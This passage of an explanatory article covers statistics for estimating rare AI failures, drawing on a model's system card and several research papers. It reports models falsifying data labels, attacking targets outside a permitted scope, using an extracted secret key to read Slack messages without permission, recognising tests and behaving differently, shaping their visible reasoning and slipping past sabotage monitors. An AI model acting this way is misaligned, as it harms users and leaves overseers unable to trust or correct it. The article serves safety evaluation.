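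According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508, a standard for safety equipment, highly recommends statistical testing for software at its strictest level, with the caveat that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

### What the counts for GPT-6 Astra show

The GPT-6 Astra card gives counts as well as rates. In it, OpenAI reports results from its own simulation of coding tasks, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), and from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. The intervals below are 95% Wilson intervals, except in the row with no failures, which uses the rule of three.

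| Test | Model | Failures | Trials | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: serious flags in simulated coding tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol | 73 | 54,218 | 0.135% | 0.107% to 0.169% |
| Same test | Astra | 34 | 54,218 | 0.063% | 0.045% to 0.088% |
| Apollo: falsified data labels | GPT-5.6 Sol | 36 | 100 | 36% | 27% to 46% |
| Same test | Astra | 17 | 10,000 | 0.17% | 0.11% to 0.27% |
| Same test, prompt explains the harm | Astra | 0 | 20,000 | 0% | 0% to 0.015% |
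| AISI: attacks outside the permitted scope | Astra | 60 | 499 | 12.0% | 9.5% to 15.2% |
| Same test, internet access ruled out | Astra | 2 | 500 | 0.4% | 0.1% to 1.4% |

In the coding simulation, the two models' intervals don't overlap, so the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance. The reported reduction is 53%, but with only 107 flags in total, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 30% to 69%.

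The comparison also depends on how well the monitoring model detected misbehaviour in each model. It relied on their chains of thought, and Astra's is less revealing than Sol's. If the monitor detected 90% of Sol's serious misbehaviour but only 42% of Astra's, the two models' true rates would be equal. Only a large difference like this would explain the whole improvement, so at least some of it is probably real.

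Neither model received a flag at the highest severity, which OpenAI reserves for actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan. By the rule of three, this result excludes only rates above about one in 18,000 tasks. A company that ran a million similar tasks could therefore see up to 55 such actions without contradicting the test.

In Apollo's test, the model worked on a simulated research task about the welfare of AI systems and sometimes falsified the data labels. Sol did this so often that 100 runs were more than enough to reveal it. If Apollo had run Astra only 100 times, it would have had an 84% chance of seeing no falsification. When the prompt explained how inaccurate data would harm welfare, Astra produced no false labels in 20,000 runs. At its rate without the explanation, it would have produced about 34, so the explanation clearly made a difference.

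AISI gave Astra difficult cybersecurity challenges in which internet access seemed to be on by accident. When the instructions didn't say whether internet access was allowed, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, for example by trying to get malicious code into an open-source project. Every target was simulated. Clearer instructions cut the rate about thirtyfold, but the interval for the remaining rate is wide, from about 110 to about 1,400 attacks per 100,000 such tasks.

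In one test, OpenAI planted a vulnerable service near a very hard hacking problem, as a target that the model should leave alone. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol mounted a substantial attack on the planted service in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did. OpenAI writes that this result "does not establish that Astra would respect every authorization boundary", because the test covers only two planted services and one unusual kind of task.

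The coding simulation supports that caution. In one task, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. Astra extracted a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages without asking permission. More runs of the planted-service test would narrow the interval around its estimated failure rate but would not have revealed this failure.

### Forecasting from near misses

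A pass-or-fail test treats all passes alike, whether the model had no chance of failing or a 5% chance. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use the difference to forecast failures that the test is too small to contain. Their method has five steps:

1. For each test query, estimate its elicitation probability p, which is the chance that a response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. The direct way is to run the query many times and count. If the behaviour is one specific output, the developer can calculate p from the probabilities that the model gives to each word.
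2. Convert each p into a score, −ln(−ln p). The score rises with p and spreads out the very small probabilities.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each one, find S, the share of queries that score at least as high, and fit a straight line: ln S = a × score + b. The slope a is negative, because higher scores are rarer.
4. Choose n, the number of queries expected in deployment. The line predicts that one query in n will score above −(ln n + b)/a.
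5. Convert that score back into a probability. This is the forecast for the riskiest query in deployment.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the mathematics of maxima and other extremes. The upper tails of many distributions approach one of three shapes. The method assumes the Gumbel shape, for which ln S is nearly a straight line.

Here is an invented example. An evaluator tests 1,000 queries. The tenth-riskiest has an elicitation probability of 0.01% and the riskiest 0.1%. Running every query once would probably show no failures, but a line through those two points gives this forecast:

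| Number of queries | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1 million | 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the riskiest query | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.56% | 2.1% | 5.4% | 11% |

In a deployment of ten million queries, the riskiest query would therefore produce the behaviour about one time in nine. The same line can forecast how many queries will exceed a given risk, or the chance that at least one response in the deployment will show the behaviour.

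Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. They generated 100,000 queries for each substance, used 100 to 1,000 of them to make a forecast, and compared the forecast with the results on 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast for the riskiest query was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. When they used 900 queries to forecast 90,000, that share was 86%.

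The main method, which fits a line to the ten highest scores, was off by a factor of about 50 on average. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, was off by a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the main method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make an unsafe model look ready for release.

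Most of these forecasts concerned the probability of one exact sentence or keyword, which takes little compute to calculate but isn't quite what a developer wants to know. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled full responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted any response that contained a telltale keyword. Their forecasts were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the riskiest query would succeed more than half the time.

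They also forecast how likely Claude 3.5 Sonnet was to choose a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to multiple-choice questions under different system prompts. The forecasts were off by 5 percentage points on average, but by 14 points on questions where no system prompt in the test had made the bad answer the more likely one, which are the cases where a developer most needs a forecast.

These deployments were at most 1,000 times larger than the test. A real deployment could be a million times larger, and nobody has checked whether the line stays straight that far out.

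### Training a model to fail predictably

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) used real user prompts marked as toxic and measured the chance that a model would begin its response with an offensive word. The forecast underestimated the highest risk for all eleven models they tested.

A rare kind of prompt can cause an error like this. If one prompt in 100 million makes a model likely to comply with a harmful request, a test of a million prompts has about a 1% chance of including one, while a deployment of ten billion would include about 100. If the test includes none, its ten highest scores all come from ordinary prompts and carry little information about the dangerous kind. The line can also be wrong because the true tail curves, or because chance affects which prompts make the top ten.

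Their solution is to change the model instead of the forecasting method. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small test set and a large set that stands in for deployment. They use the first to forecast the highest scores in the second, then adjust the model to reduce the error. To stop the model from matching a forecast by becoming more dangerous, they allow only adjustments that would lower an input's risk.

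In one experiment, a model had to keep a password secret. The new training cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60, or the typical error by a factor of roughly eight. Training the model directly to lower its risk cut the squared error by a factor of less than six, but the two methods lowered the worst-case risk by about the same amount. In a simple game where an agent had to avoid rare traps, the new training cut the squared error by a factor of 14, but ordinary training for a high score did about as well.

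The gains on real prompts were smaller. A version of the training that changes the model as little as possible reduced squared error on the toxic prompts by a median factor of 3.3. The training also needs examples of the rare inputs in its larger set, so it offers little protection against kinds of input nobody has thought of. The idea is promising, but so far researchers have tried it on models of up to 8 billion parameters, which are small by current standards.

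### Producing rare failures on purpose

A failure can also be rare because the model responds badly to a given query only once in thousands of attempts. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to five small open models. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each complied with 1.6% of the requests when they gave their single most likely answer. Over 10,000 attempts per request, Llama complied at least once with 74% of the requests and Qwen with 64%.

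Those last figures are sensitive to grading errors. A language model decided which responses were harmful, and if it wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000, it would flag at least one response to 63% of the requests that had only harmless responses. Angell and colleagues' results show that sampling a single answer per request misses a lot of variation, but people would have to read the flagged responses to confirm how many of the rare failures were real.

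Sampling 10,000 responses to every query is expensive. Angell and colleagues reduce the cost with importance sampling, an established method that makes a rare event common and then corrects for having done so. They create an unsafe version of the model by adding a fixed pattern to its internal signals, and sample responses from that version. They then weight each harmful response x by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe version:

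estimated failure rate = (1/k) × sum of p(x)/q(x) over the harmful responses

Here k is the number of responses, p(x) is the original model's probability of writing response x, and q(x) is the unsafe version's. Suppose the original model responds harmfully once in 10,000 attempts and the unsafe version does so 20% of the time. In 500 responses, the unsafe version produces about 100 harmful ones. If each of those was 2,000 times more likely under the unsafe version, the estimate of the original model's failure rate is (100/2,000)/500, or one in 10,000. If we sampled 500 responses from the original model instead, there would be a 95% chance that none were harmful.

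In their experiments, importance sampling matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer responses. They also used it to estimate rates of hallucination and sycophancy with about 5% of the usual number of samples. It could therefore greatly reduce the number of responses needed for the first step of Jones and colleagues' forecast.

The method works only if the unsafe version fails in the same ways as the original. If the original has a kind of failure that the unsafe version almost never produces, a small sample will probably miss it and the estimate will be too low. The evaluator also needs access to the model's internal signals and word probabilities, which developers of closed models rarely give to outsiders. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that causing severe failures on purpose can be dangerous even during a test, especially if the model is an agent with real tools.

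### Unfamiliar queries and repeated trials

All these calculations assume that the test's queries resemble those in deployment. If 1% of real queries are of a kind that the test left out, and a model fails on 10% of those, its failure rate is one in 1,000, even if it passed three million test queries and so seemed to fail less than once in a million. Jones and colleagues didn't study differences between test and deployment queries, but they acknowledge that attackers adapt and that users find new uses for a model. Angell and colleagues found that even innocently rewording a request could change the probability of a harmful response by several orders of magnitude.

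The trials also have to be independent. Suppose an evaluator runs 50 scenarios ten times each and sees no failures. If the ten runs of a scenario always give the same result, the test contains only 50 independent trials, and the upper limit on the failure rate is 6% instead of 0.6%. With a correlation of 0.5 between runs of the same scenario, the formula for correlated judges gives the equivalent of 91 independent trials and a limit of about 3.3%.

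Apollo's 20,000 runs without a failure all tested one simulated task. They are strong evidence that Astra rarely falsifies labels in that task under those instructions, but they provide little more evidence about other tasks than a single scenario would.

### When the model recognises the test

Astra shows signs of evaluation awareness more often than earlier models. In OpenAI's coding simulation, its written reasoning showed such signs in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. In Apollo's tests, Astra showed signs of awareness in 41.1% of samples at the second-highest reasoning effort and 50.6% at the highest, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the second-highest.

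If a model never fails when it recognises a test, the recognised trials carry no information about its behaviour in real use. When it recognises a share w of n trials and passes them all, the rule of three becomes:

p ≈ 3 / (n × (1 − w))

If w is 50.6%, Apollo's 20,000 clean runs would give an upper limit of 0.03% instead of 0.015%. This correction is small, but w covers only the awareness that a model writes down, so the true share could be higher. Astra is also much better than its predecessors at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. In one comparison of medium-length reasoning, it followed instructions about the form or content of that reasoning 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol.

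By the same arithmetic, if both models misbehaved equally often in coding tasks they thought were real, and never in ones they recognised as tests, Astra would have had to recognise about 55% of the tasks as tests to receive so few flags. That is nearly six times the share in which it wrote that it was being tested. Awareness of being tested could therefore explain part of Astra's improvement, but probably not all of it.

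Apollo's result is harder to interpret. Astra would have had to recognise more than 99% of the runs as tests for awareness alone to explain the difference from Sol. This could have happened because every run repeats the same task, so a model that recognises it once may recognise it nearly every time. Apollo concludes that, with so much awareness and only three days of testing, the low rates of misbehaviour it found aren't substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

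Awareness of being tested can also make a model behave worse. AISI can't yet tell whether Astra attacked outside targets only because it had identified them as simulated. If it did, the attacks would be much weaker evidence of what it would do to real targets. But AISI notes that in earlier security incidents, models from other developers wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting outside their permitted scope.

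### What monitoring adds after release

Monitoring a model in real use avoids several of these problems. The queries come from real users, contain fewer signs of a test, and soon outnumber the trials an evaluator could run. At Astra's simulated rate, a million real coding tasks would produce about 630 serious flags, enough to estimate the flag rate to within about 8% of its value, compared with about a third for the 34 flags in the simulation. OpenAI now monitors all use of Astra with tools, both internally and by customers.

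Monitoring can also give a warning before the first failure. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability in live traffic and using their line to forecast how long a deployment can continue at low risk. They haven't tested this, but it would let a developer update the forecast as users' behaviour changed.

A developer can limit the harm from early failures by releasing a model in stages. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, if each stage is as large as all previous use combined, a model with a clean record has an even chance of getting through the next stage without a failure. Going straight from 10,000 test conversations to a million real ones makes at least one failure almost certain. Small stages are a sensible way to find failures that people can undo, but the developer also needs other protection where the first failure could kill someone.

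The monitor also has to notice the failures. If it catches a share s of them, n uses without an alert put the upper limit on the failure rate at:

3 / (n × s)

If the monitor catches only half of all failures, twice as many clean uses are needed. If it never catches some kind of failure (s = 0), no amount of use will reveal that kind. OpenAI tested monitors by instructing Astra to sabotage company systems while hiding what it was doing. A sensitive monitor that saw both Astra's reasoning and its actions caught nearly every successful attempt. The monitoring system that OpenAI uses in practice was less reliable, and Astra sometimes avoided triggering the top-priority alert that calls in the security team. Deliberately poor work was even harder to detect, because it can look exactly like an honest mistake.
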